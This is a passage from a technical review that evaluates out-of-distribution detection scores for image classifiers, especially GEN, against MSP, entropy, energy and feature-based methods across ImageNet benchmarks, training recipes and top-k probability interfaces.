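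Hendrycks and colleagues tested two simpler scores, MSP and MaxLogit, with more classes. They used networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K that has more than 10,000 classes. As OOD data they collected *Species*, over 700,000 photographs of more than a thousand species that are not in ImageNet-21K. The table gives the AUROC averaged over ten groups of species.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit |
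|---|---|---|
| TResNet-M | 54.6 | 63.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 53.7 | 61.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 54.7 | 62.5 |

MSP was barely better than chance on average. It was worse than chance with every network on all six animal groups, which included fish, insects and mammals. This means the networks were usually more confident about unknown animals than about familiar images. MaxLogit was better on average, but it did worse than MSP on mammals with two of the three networks.

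The number of classes doesn't fully explain the low AUROCs, because the *Species* images are also closer to the known classes than the usual OOD sets are. The test predates GEN and doesn't include any entropy score. GEN tolerates probability being split among similar classes, which might help here, but the tail of small probabilities would be ten times as long.

Species recognition would be a natural place to test truncation, since it often involves thousands of similar classes. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (2024), in *COOD*, combined several OOD measures into one detector for this task and found that different measures mattered for different purposes, which is a reason not to expect one score to work everywhere. *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025) compares 37 methods on insects and reports that new species from the same region as the known ones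 are harder to detect than species from elsewhere. Neither finding indicates how many probabilities GEN should keep.

### When the interface returns only the top few

Some services, commonly those for language models, return only the largest few probabilities. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at the time. Researchers mostly use these to estimate a model's uncertainty or detect made-up answers rather than to recognise new classes, but the mathematics of the missing tail is the same.

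A user who has the top k probabilities can exactly compute MSP, LogitGap with N up to k, and GEN with M up to k. The user also knows the total probability of the missing classes, because probabilities sum to one, but not how that total is divided among them.

For example, suppose an interface for a 1,000-class classifier returns only five probabilities: 0.70, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The other 995 sum to 0.05. The five known probabilities contribute 0.93 nats to the Shannon entropy. The rest contribute between 0.15 nats, if one class has all of the remaining 0.05, and 0.49 nats, if all 995 classes share it equally. The full entropy is therefore between 1.08 and 1.42 nats.

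*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) uses the same kind of upper bound for language models. The bound is tighter if the model samples from a limited number of tokens, such as 50, because the missing probability can then be spread over fewer tokens.

GEN's default settings, γ = 0.1 and M = 100, leave much more uncertainty: the sum for this example could be anything from 4.6 to 48.5. Five probabilities are therefore too few to compute default GEN, even though they cover 95% of the total. *HALT* (2026) reports that the top 20 tokens hold 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 language models. That is often enough to estimate Shannon entropy closely, but GEN depends on the number of small probabilities as well as their total.

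M can instead be set to the number of probabilities returned, but the smaller M is, the more probability the sum can leave out. With M = 5, the example, which has 70% on one class, has a GEN sum of 3.85. A completely uniform prediction over 1,000 classes has a sum of only 2.51, so GEN would rate it as *more* familiar than the example.

Researchers working with language models handle the missing probability in two ways. *Certain but not Probable?* assigns it to a single extra token called "other", which slightly underestimates the entropy because it treats many outcomes as one. Adding this extra term to GEN with M = 5 gives scores of 4.59 for the example and 3.09 for the uniform prediction, so the order is still wrong.

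*HALT* instead rescales the top probabilities to sum to one. The GEN sum is then 3.86 for the example and 4.16 for the uniform prediction, which puts them in the right order. But rescaling discards the total probability of the missing classes, which is 0.05 for the example and 0.995 for the uniform prediction. When an interface returns only a few probabilities, MSP is the safer default because it needs no assumption about the rest.

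## How large was the improvement in the original ImageNet tests?

In the tests Liu and colleagues published with GEN in 2023, GEN raised the average AUROC from MSP's 81.6% to 85.7% and lowered the average FPR95 from 61.5% to 54.5%. Replacing MSP with Shannon entropy would have achieved more than a third of the AUROC gain. The improvement varied between the six networks, and GEN was not the best score on one of them.

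### Six networks and four OOD sets

Liu and colleagues followed the protocol that Wang and colleagues had used to test ViM. The ID data were the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K, and the OOD sets were OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. They used six networks with publicly released weights: the convolutional networks BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D, and the transformers ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin. The networks' accuracy on the validation images ranged from 80.5% to 85.4%. Liu and colleagues set GEN's γ to 0.1 and M to 100 throughout.

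The averages give every OOD set equal weight, so the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O count as much as the 17,632 of OpenImage-O. The tests used one trained network per architecture, so they do not show how much the results would change with retraining.

| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 85.74 | 54.53 |
| Shannon entropy | 83.09 | 57.63 |
| ODIN | 81.98 | 57.44 |
| MaxLogit | 81.85 | 57.85 |
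| MSP | 81.55 | 61.51 |
| Energy | 80.08 | 61.05 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP would miss about 615 of every 1,000 OOD images. GEN, the best-performing score in the table, would miss about 545.

GEN's AUROC is 4.2 points higher than MSP's. About 1.5 of those points come from switching from MSP to Shannon entropy, and the other 2.7 come from switching from Shannon entropy to GEN's formula. For FPR95, the switch to Shannon entropy accounts for 3.9 points of the 7.0-point improvement.

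Truncation may not account for any of the 2.7-point difference. Liu and colleagues list the formula for Shannon entropy, like GEN's, as a sum over the M largest probabilities, so they may have truncated both scores. If so, the whole difference would come from GEN's greater sensitivity to small probabilities.

Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that GEN improves average AUROC by "at least 3.5%" over other post-hoc methods. GEN does beat ODIN by 3.8 points, and the methods that score below ODIN by more, but it leads Shannon entropy, its closest alternative and a baseline in their own tables, by less than 3.5 points.

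### Results by network

The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Network | MSP | Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97 / 78.69 | 78.61 / 80.94 | 80.00 / 81.00 |
| DeiT | 79.44 / 66.22 | 80.61 / 61.78 | 84.61 / 59.68 |
| RepVGG | 78.02 / 70.83 | 79.01 / 71.81 | 81.33 / 66.00 |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99 / 68.10 | 78.82 / 66.41 | 82.75 / 62.08 |
| Swin | 87.58 / 43.36 | 89.60 / 34.40 | 91.46 / 32.28 |
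| ViT | 89.33 / 41.89 | 91.91 / 30.41 | 94.31 / 26.14 |

GEN has a higher AUROC than MSP in all 24 combinations of six networks and four OOD sets, and it beats Shannon entropy in 22 of them. Its average lead over Shannon entropy ranges from 1.4 points on BiT to 4.0 on DeiT.

But the choice of network matters more than the choice of score. MSP on ViT or Swin has a higher average AUROC than GEN on any of the other four networks. Wang and colleagues attribute ViT and Swin's better results to pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K.

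ViT is an exception to Liu and colleagues' statement that GEN has the best AUROC across architectures. Energy reaches 94.89% on ViT, ODIN 94.57% and MaxLogit 94.56%, all slightly above GEN's 94.31%. Energy also has a lower FPR95 than GEN, 22.5% against 26.1%. ViT is the network where leaving out the smaller probabilities did not help, so M = 100 may suit it poorly. A user with access to ViT's logits would do better with energy.

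On BiT, GEN has a higher AUROC than MSP but a worse FPR95 on all four OOD sets. GEN probably gives some in-distribution images very low scores, which lowers the threshold, so more OOD images pass. GEN's AUROC lead over Shannon entropy on BiT comes almost entirely from ImageNet-O, where it is 5.7 points higher. On the other three sets, their AUROCs differ by at most about 0.2 points.

The BiT results are also the hardest to reproduce. Liu and colleagues reran all the scores except ODIN, whose results they copied from Wang and colleagues. Both groups used the official BiT weights, but their AUROCs on OpenImage-O differ considerably:

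| Score on BiT, OpenImage-O | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.16 | 83.05 |
| MaxLogit | 85.67 | 82.33 |
| Energy | 84.77 | 80.59 |
| GEN | not tested | 83.77 |

GEN beats MaxLogit in the new run but scores below MaxLogit's older result. Whatever lowered the other scores may have lowered GEN's too, so this doesn't show that MaxLogit is better. But it makes the comparison with ODIN unreliable, because ODIN's results come from the older run. ODIN appears slightly better than MaxLogit on average in Liu and colleagues' tables, but both average 82.0% in Wang and colleagues' run.

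### Results by OOD set

The next table averages over the six networks instead, again with AUROC before FPR95.

| OOD set | MSP | Shannon entropy | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 86.62 / 55.87 | 87.93 / 52.06 | 83.91 / 55.87 | 89.83 / 49.04 |
| Textures | 82.58 / 63.20 | 83.97 / 59.18 | 80.52 / 62.79 | 86.19 / 55.65 |
| iNaturalist | 90.45 / 44.01 | 91.48 / 41.56 | 86.89 / 51.55 | 93.27 / 35.59 |
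| ImageNet-O | 66.56 / 82.97 | 68.99 / 77.71 | 69.01 / 73.99 | 73.69 / 77.83 |

Two of the Shannon entropy figures here differ from those in Liu and colleagues' supplement. The supplement gives an average AUROC of 81.98% on OpenImage-O and an average FPR95 of 70.71% on ImageNet-O, but the results for the six networks average 87.93% and 77.71%. The misprints make Shannon entropy look worse than MSP on OpenImage-O and better than every other score on ImageNet-O. The overall averages for Shannon entropy, 83.09% AUROC and 57.63% FPR95, are correct.

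GEN's AUROC gain over MSP is 7.1 points on ImageNet-O and between 2.8 and 3.6 on the other sets. Part of the gain on ImageNet-O probably reflects that set's built-in bias against MSP. Without ImageNet-O, GEN's average lead over MSP falls from 4.2 points to 3.2, and its average lead over Shannon entropy falls from 2.7 to 2.0.

GEN does less well on ImageNet-O when measured by FPR95. Energy has the lowest average FPR95 there, at 74.0%, compared with 77.8% for GEN, and Shannon entropy is level with GEN. With the BiT model, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, GEN also accepts 97.3% of ImageNet-O images, which is worse than the 95% expected from accepting images at random at the same rate.

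ImageNet-O is also an unusual test for ViT and Swin, the two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Hendrycks and colleagues drew its images from the larger ImageNet collection and advised against testing networks trained on that collection, because the task would become trivial. The task was not trivial for ViT and Swin, on which GEN's AUROC was 89.7% and 84.5%, but it was much easier than for the other four networks, on which GEN averaged 67.0%. The higher figures may partly reflect earlier training on similar images rather than an ability to recognise something new.

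### Did tuning on the test sets inflate the results?

Liu and colleagues tuned γ and M on the four test sets, while MSP, Shannon entropy, MaxLogit and energy had no comparable settings to tune. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that tuning on test samples can produce over-optimistic results, and instead tunes on a separate OOD set that shares no classes with the test set.

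That solution requires additional OOD images, which users may not have. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that no earlier work had formally addressed tuning a detector without such images. One existing workaround is to use images of random noise instead, but these look nothing like the photographs a classifier is likely to receive.

Liu and colleagues' check on the unseen SUN and Places scenes gives some idea of how much the tuning mattered. GEN's average AUROC there was 83.89%, only 0.8 points above MSP's 83.08%. The table shows GEN's lead in percentage points on the original sets and on these two.

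| Compared with | AUROC lead: original sets | AUROC lead: SUN and Places | FPR95 lead: original sets | FPR95 lead: SUN and Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.2 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| MaxLogit | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Energy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

GEN's lead over MSP was much smaller on SUN and Places than on the original sets. The main reason is probably that MSP does relatively well on scenes. It was slightly worse than MaxLogit on the original sets but 2.4 points better on SUN and Places. If tuning had greatly inflated GEN's AUROC, its leads over MaxLogit and energy should have shrunk too, but the lead over MaxLogit fell only slightly and the lead over energy did not fall.

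The FPR95 results are less reassuring, because GEN's lead shrank against all three scores. Tuning may have contributed, but so may the quality of the new test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an object from a known class in 59.5% of the Places images they could judge. Some Places categories directly overlap with ImageNet classes, as cornfields do with corn. Wang and colleagues had also warned that many images in SUN and Places were indistinguishable from images of known classes.

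Such images can hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them from a sample of Places, the FPR95 of a ViT fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 with the better detector, Mahalanobis. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar problem with a more recent network, EVA02-L. The best FPR95 of any detector was 25.3% on the full Places set but 9.2% on a small cleaned sample. GEN's lead on SUN and Places might therefore be larger if the sets contained only unfamiliar images.

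The check left out Shannon entropy, so it can't show whether GEN's own formula was still an improvement on these images. If Shannon entropy had kept its 1.5-point lead over MSP, its AUROC on SUN and Places would have been about 84.6%, higher than GEN's, but that lead may well have shrunk too.

### What access to the features adds

Liu and colleagues also combined GEN with methods that use the classifier's features. These combinations show how much a user loses by having only the probabilities. The table gives averages over the six networks and the four original OOD sets.

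| Detector | Requires training data | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | no | 85.74 | 54.53 |
| GEN with per-image clipping | no | 86.04 | 54.52 |
| KL Matching | yes | 85.07 | 55.11 |
| Feature residual alone | yes | 87.42 | 53.02 |
| ViM | yes | 90.45 | 44.33 |
| GEN with feature residual | yes | 90.55 | 44.21 |

Per-image clipping is a variant of the method in *ReAct* (2021), which caps features at a value set from ID data, for example the 90th percentile. Liu and colleagues set the cap from the image's own features instead, so their variant needs no training data. They use the 99.95th percentile, which clips only about the largest feature on a network with 2,048 features.

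This raises average AUROC by only 0.3 points, mostly because RepVGG improved from 81.3% to 82.9%. No other network changed by more than about 0.2 points. Using the original ReAct with GEN gives a larger gain, to an average of 87.25%. That figure is approximate because the main paper reports 82.0% for the combination on BiT, while the supplement reports 84.6%.

The feature residual helps much more. It is the length of the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. ViM multiplies the residual by a factor estimated from training data and subtracts the result from the energy score. Liu and colleagues instead multiply GEN's score by the residual, so they don't need a scaling factor. GEN's score is negative, so a larger residual lowers the combined score and makes the image look more like an OOD input.

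Adding the residual raises GEN's average AUROC by 4.8 points and lowers its FPR95 by 10.3 points. Both changes are larger than GEN's improvements over MSP. On BiT, the FPR95 for Textures falls from 77.9% to 5.8%. But detection gets worse on DeiT, where the residual raises the average FPR95 from 59.7% to 67.5%.

On the original sets, GEN with the residual and ViM are practically tied, and each has the higher AUROC on three of the six networks. On SUN and Places, GEN with the residual reaches an AUROC of 86.7%, against 83.5% for ViM. This fits energy's weak performance on those scenes, since GEN replaces the energy part of ViM.

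KL Matching needs ID images but not features. Its overall results are slightly worse than GEN's, but on BiT its FPR95 is 56.5%, compared with 81.0% for GEN. BiT's probabilities therefore contain useful information that GEN doesn't use. GEN treats all classes alike, whereas the class averages in KL Matching can show which classes normally receive probability together.

### The disagreement over GradNorm

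GradNorm is the main counterexample to the idea that adding feature information helps. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measure how strongly the last layer's weights would change if one trained the network toward a uniform prediction for the image. For these weights, the score reduces to a simple product:

(sum of absolute feature values) × sum_j |p_j − 1/C|

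The second factor is the L1 distance of the probabilities from a uniform distribution. Huang and colleagues argued that combining it with the size of the features separates ID and OOD images better than either factor alone. On a BiT network, GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 86.3% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, compared with 82.7% for the energy score.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GradNorm had an average AUROC of only 55.8% over the six networks. It reached 90.3% on ViT but was worse than chance on DeiT, ResNet-50-D and Swin. GradNorm multiplies feature size by the L1 distance, and feature size caused the failure on Swin, where unfamiliar images usually had larger features than familiar ones. On iNaturalist, feature size alone had an AUROC of 4.1%, the L1 distance alone had 94.6%, and their product had 33.8%. Averaged over the four OOD sets, the L1 distance had an AUROC of 89.1%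 on Swin, close to Shannon entropy's 89.6% and below GEN's 91.5%.

The comparison between GEN and GradNorm on BiT also depended on the model's weights. Huang and colleagues supplied a fine-tuned version with an accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 81.3% for the official version. On iNaturalist, GradNorm had a higher AUROC than GEN with the fine-tuned weights (90.5% against 89.0%) but a lower one with the official weights (86.1% against 88.7%). GEN had the higher AUROC on OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O with both versions. However, GradNorm had the better FPR95 on all four OOD sets with both versions, so the choice between the two methods on BiT depends on the metric.

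## Do the gains hold in independent tests?

On a standard ResNet-50, GEN beats MSP on far-OOD images by about as much as Liu and colleagues reported in 2023. Its advantage on near-OOD images is much smaller. It is also only slightly ahead of energy and MaxLogit, which trailed it by several points in the 2023 tests. Differences in the networks' training probably explain much of this discrepancy.

### Simple scores from 10 to 1,000 classes

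OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares detectors on the same networks and test sets. It also keeps tuning images separate from test images. If a detector has settings, the software tries several values on held-out ID images and separate OOD images, then runs the test with the values that gave the highest AUROC on those images. For ImageNet, the OOD tuning set is 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

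The main results of Zhang and colleagues do not include GEN, but they show how simpler scores compare on classifiers with 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 classes. The table gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC. "Scaled MSP" is MSP after temperature scaling.

| Known classes | MSP | Scaled MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 88.03 / 90.73 | 88.09 / 90.97 | 87.58 / 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.90 / 78.74 | 80.91 / 79.77 |
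| ImageNet-200 (200) | 83.34 / 90.13 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 82.50 / 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000) | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.14 / 87.56 | 75.89 / 89.47 |

The first three rows are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, and the last row comes from a single ResNet-50. MaxLogit and energy differ by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and both versions of ImageNet.

The images, OOD sets and networks change along with the number of classes, so reading straight down the table would be misleading. Two pairs of rows are more comparable. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers have the same architecture and are tested on the same four far-OOD sets. Energy's far-OOD lead over MSP grows from 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 2.0 on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K and has the same OOD sets. The lead grows from 0.7 points on ImageNet-200 to 4.2 on ImageNet-1K.

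Both increases fit the idea that MSP performs worse when many known classes are similar. But accuracy also falls within each pair, from 95.1% to 77.3% on CIFAR and from 86.4% to 76.2% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet pair uses two different networks. The 0.5-point difference on CIFAR-10 is too small to trust because energy's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across training runs.

Energy loses this advantage on near-OOD images, where MSP does better on three of the four datasets. Temperature scaling improves MSP in all eight comparisons, with the largest gains on ImageNet-1K.

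Methods that alter the features can do much better than MSP on one dataset and much worse on another. ASH removes an image's weaker features, scales up the rest and computes an energy score. It reached a far-OOD AUROC of 95.74% on ImageNet-1K, 10.5 points above MSP, but 78.49% on CIFAR-10, 12.2 points below MSP. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best on every dataset.

### GEN on the standard ResNet-50

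Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report GEN's results under this protocol in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, a paper about another detector, SCALE. They used the same ResNet-50 and five OOD sets. Their average AUROCs for MSP and energy match the earlier ones to two decimals, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The table gives AUROC.

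| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Near average | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.09 | 79.95 | 88.41 | 82.43 | 84.86 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Scaled MSP | 72.87 | 81.41 | 90.50 | 84.95 | 87.22 | 77.14 | 87.56 |
| Energy | 72.08 | 79.70 | 90.63 | 88.70 | 89.06 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| MaxLogit | 72.51 | 80.41 | 91.16 | 88.39 | 89.17 | 76.46 | 89.58 |
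| GEN | 72.01 | 81.70 | 92.44 | 87.60 | 89.26 | 76.85 | 89.77 |
| ASH-S | 74.72 | 84.54 | 97.72 | 97.87 | 93.82 | 79.63 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 77.35 | 85.37 | 98.02 | 97.63 | 93.95 | 81.36 | 96.53 |

GEN beats MSP by 4.5 points on far-OOD inputs, and by at least 4.0 points on each of the three far-OOD sets. On near-OOD inputs it leads by only 0.8 points, and all of that lead comes from NINCO, as GEN and MSP are practically tied on SSB-hard.

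Scaled MSP has a slightly higher near-OOD average than GEN, 77.14% against 76.85%. If unfamiliar inputs are likely to resemble the known classes, adjusting the temperature might therefore help as much as switching to GEN. GEN is clearly better on far-OOD images, by 2.2 points.

GEN is ahead of energy and MaxLogit on both averages, but by less than a point, which is hardly a reason to prefer it when the logits are available. The result is more useful to someone who has only probabilities, because GEN performs about as well on this network as scores that need the logits.

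Images of known classes in the OOD sets may hide part of GEN's advantage. Among the five scores that use only probabilities or logits, GEN is the best on NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. It falls behind on SSB-hard and Textures, the two sets in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found the most images of known classes. This could be a coincidence, since there are only five sets and GEN leads MaxLogit by just 0.09 points on OpenImage-O. Textures may also favour energy for some other reason.

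SCALE shows how much more a detector can achieve with access to the features. For each image, it divides the sum of all the features by the sum of the strongest 15% to get a ratio r. It then multiplies every feature by e^r, recomputes the logits and takes the energy. If the strongest features make up half of the total, r is 2 and the multiplier is 7.4, and if they make up 60%, the multiplier falls to 5.3. Xu and colleagues found that the strongest features usually make up a smaller share of the total on familiar images, so SCALE raises the energy of those images more.

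SCALE's AUROC is 4.5 points above GEN's on near-OOD images and 6.8 points above it on far-OOD images. Both gaps are larger than GEN's improvements over MSP.

None of these comparisons includes Shannon entropy. In the 2023 tests, replacing MSP with Shannon entropy gave more than a third of GEN's gain in AUROC. The ResNet-50 results confirm that GEN improves on MSP, but they can't show how much of the improvement comes from GEN's particular formula.

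### How the metric and test sets change the result

GEN's advantage looks even larger in FPR95 on far-OOD images, where Xu and colleagues report 35.6% for GEN, 51.5% for MSP, 38.4% for energy and 38.2% for MaxLogit. On near-OOD images, GEN and MSP are almost level, at 65.3% and 65.7%.

However, these figures probably follow OpenOOD's reversed definition of FPR95, which treats OOD images as positive and counts rejected ID images. Xu and colleagues describe ID images as positive, but their results suggest that they used both conventions.

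MSP and energy were each tested twice on iNaturalist, once with OpenOOD and once with the setup from the ReAct paper. Both tests used a ResNet-50, and the two networks had nearly the same accuracy.

| Setup | MSP: AUROC / FPR95 | Energy: AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD v1.5 | 88.41 / 43.34 | 90.63 / 31.33 |
| ReAct setup | 87.74 / 54.99 | 89.95 / 55.72 |

The AUROCs differ by less than a point between the OpenOOD and ReAct setups, but energy's FPR95 differs by 24 points. By FPR95, energy appears far better than MSP under OpenOOD but slightly worse in the ReAct setup. Reversing the positive class would have this kind of effect, because it leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95.

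The likely reason is that a few ID images have very low energy scores, which pull down a threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. A threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images depends instead on the highest-scoring OOD images. GEN's 16-point far-OOD improvement over MSP therefore may not carry over to a detector whose threshold is set using ID images, the only option for a user without OOD images.

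The choice of OOD sets can change a score's lead just as much. Xu and colleagues also tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 using six older OOD sets. Energy's average AUROC was 6.8 points above MSP's, compared with 2.0 points on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets. Energy led by 11.0 points on LSUN-R, one of the six sets, which contains resized scene photographs, but by only 3.4 points on Places365, which also contains scenes.

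Zhang and colleagues exclude LSUN-R because obvious artifacts in its images make detection trivial. A score can do well on it by detecting the artifacts rather than the new classes. The two tests also used different networks, so the artifacts may not explain all of the difference in the energy score's lead.

GEN's lead is less convincing on classifiers with few classes. In Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, GEN barely beat MSP on AUROC and had a worse FPR95. The far-OOD gain on ImageNet is therefore not evidence that GEN will help a ten-class classifier.

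### Fifty-six ways to train one network

The standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.2%, lower than many networks in use. Newer training recipes raise accuracy without changing the architecture, by altering the training images, softening the labels or training for longer. They can also change how well a detector works.

Some training methods help, including AugMix, which trains a network on blends of several altered copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC of MSP from 76.0% to 77.5% on near-OOD inputs and from 85.2% to 86.7% on far-OOD inputs. Retraining with AugMix therefore improved near-OOD detection more than replacing MSP with GEN on the standard network did. AugMix combined with ASH reached 82.2% on near-OOD inputs and 96.1% on far-OOD inputs.

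To compare the effects of a wider range of training methods, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. One used the original recipe, 15 used adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and 22 used different ways of augmenting the training images. Seven used contrastive or self-supervised learning, and ten used modern recipes that combine several techniques. The last one had random filters that training left unchanged.

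They tested 21 detectors, including GEN, on eight OOD sets. Five were the usual near-OOD and far-OOD sets. The rest were an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and a "synthetic" group of artificial images such as those a faulty sensor might produce.

The network trained with the original recipe had an average AUROC of 89.1% across all detectors and OOD sets. Only two of the other 55 networks did better, AugMix with 89.7% and AutoAugment with 89.5%. Detection generally improved as accuracy rose toward the original network's 76.2%. Among the more accurate networks, it became slightly worse on average as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08), but some recipes had very large effects.

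The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* examines three of them in detail: the image-blending methods MixUp and CutMix, and the TorchVision 2 recipe, which uses both, along with label smoothing and other techniques. The last two columns give FPR95 on iNaturalist, again with OOD as the positive class.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC, 21 detectors | MaxLogit FPR95 | ReAct FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
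| Original | 76.2 | 89.1 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct does much better than MaxLogit on the original network but worse on the most accurate one. The newer recipes change the large features that ReAct caps. With TorchVision 2, the average feature vector is about a third as long as in the original network, and far more of its entries are close to zero. The largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images then overlap much more, which also hurts MaxLogit.

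GEN appears to withstand these changes better. Krumpl and colleagues describe GEN's decline among the more accurate networks as negligible, while the declines of SCALE and ReAct are pronounced. But among the less accurate networks, most of which are adversarially trained, GEN's AUROC depends strongly on accuracy, as MSP's does.

This result could help explain why GEN's lead over MaxLogit was so much larger in the 2023 tests. On ResNet-50-D, a modified ResNet-50, GEN's average AUROC in those tests was 7.3 points above MaxLogit's. On the standard ResNet-50, its lead was less than half a point. ResNet-50-D's accuracy of at least 80.5% suggests a more modern training recipe. If such recipes harm MaxLogit much more than GEN, the two results are consistent. But this is only a hypothesis, because the architectures and OOD sets also differed.

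### Was it GEN or the tuning that adapted?

Tuning may also explain GEN's stability. Krumpl and colleagues tuned its settings using both ID and OOD images, because default settings usually suit the original recipe and could make a detector look worse on other networks. For GEN, they searched seven values of γ, from 0.01 to 10, and six values of M, from 10 to 1,000. MSP, energy and MaxLogit had no settings to adjust.

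The search could therefore compensate for a recipe that flattened the probabilities, whereas using the defaults (γ = 0.1 and M = 100) on every network could not. Krumpl and colleagues do not list the values the search selected, so their results neither support nor contradict the defaults.

Three of the seven values of γ are above 1, where GEN is no longer a generalized entropy and can rate a more evenly spread prediction as more ID-like. With good validation images, the search should avoid these values on most networks, but a search this wide relies heavily on those images.

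Flattened probabilities are a problem with some of the recipes. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, is 3.6% for the original ResNet-50 and 41.3% for the TorchVision 2 network. The TorchVision 2 network's accuracy is 80.9%, so overconfidence can account for at most 19.1 points of its gap. The network must therefore be mostly underconfident, spreading a lot of probability over other classes even for familiar images.

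A temperature below 1 would sharpen these predictions, but Krumpl and colleagues did not combine GEN with temperature scaling. On Swin, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made GEN slightly worse. Calibration error is also a poor predictor of detection performance in general. Its rank correlation with AUROC across the whole study was only −0.17.

### The detector and network have to match

Krumpl and colleagues split the variation in AUROC into separate sources. The group of OOD data accounted for 34% of it, the interaction between detector and network for 21%, and the choice of detector, averaged over networks, for only 7%. Knowing which detector suits a particular network is therefore much more informative than knowing which one works best on average.

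Every detector does poorly on near-OOD data, which partly masks this interaction. Without the near-OOD sets, the interaction's share rises to about a third.

Krumpl and colleagues also ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. A detector with no consistent advantage would have an average rank of 11. SCALE had the best average, 5.15, but its performance varied a lot and other detectors often beat it. MSP and scaled MSP were among the lower-ranked methods. They give GEN's average rank and its spread only in charts, and do not single it out as doing especially well or badly.

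GRAM, a detector that compares patterns of activity in several layers with those from training images, came close behind SCALE with an average rank of 6.54. It had done much worse than MSP on ImageNet-1K in the earlier OpenOOD results, with AUROCs of 61.7% on near-OOD data and 79.7% on far-OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that followed the original method more closely. They also added the extreme and synthetic sets, which may favour GRAM. This reversal is a reason for caution about any detector's benchmark rank, especially GEN's, because public libraries implement its formula differently.

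The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports similar results from a smaller test of vision transformers, using four versions of ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1K. They were more accurate than most of the ResNets but no better at OOD detection. Methods based on distances between features still worked fairly well, but methods that reshape the features, such as ReAct, became much worse.

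This supports Wang and colleagues' view that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, rather than the transformer architecture, explains the strong ViT results in the 2023 tests. GEN's high AUROC on that ViT may therefore not carry over to a transformer trained on less data.

### Familiar images that the classifier gets wrong

The independent tests also show a weakness that can't be seen in an overall AUROC. A classifier is often unsure about in-distribution images that it misclassifies, so a confidence-based score may flag them as OOD.

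Krumpl and colleagues measured this by splitting the ID images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The table shows the AUROC for separating each group from OOD images, and the last column shows how well the score separates the two groups from each other.

| Score | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
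| Nearest neighbour | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

MSP is slightly better than the other two when the classifier is right, and far worse when the classifier is wrong. GRAM treats correct and misclassified images alike. Krumpl and colleagues found the largest drops among methods that use only the classifier's output, a group that includes GEN.

This gives a simple reason why accuracy matters so much to these scores. For each network, the overall AUROC is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of correct and misclassified images. With MSP's values from the table, a classifier with 76% accuracy would have an AUROC of 85.2%, and one with 55% accuracy would have 80.4%. The AUROC drops almost five points even though MSP performs no worse on either group. On networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, though, the gap between the groups nearly disappears for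 every detector, so this calculation would not apply to them.

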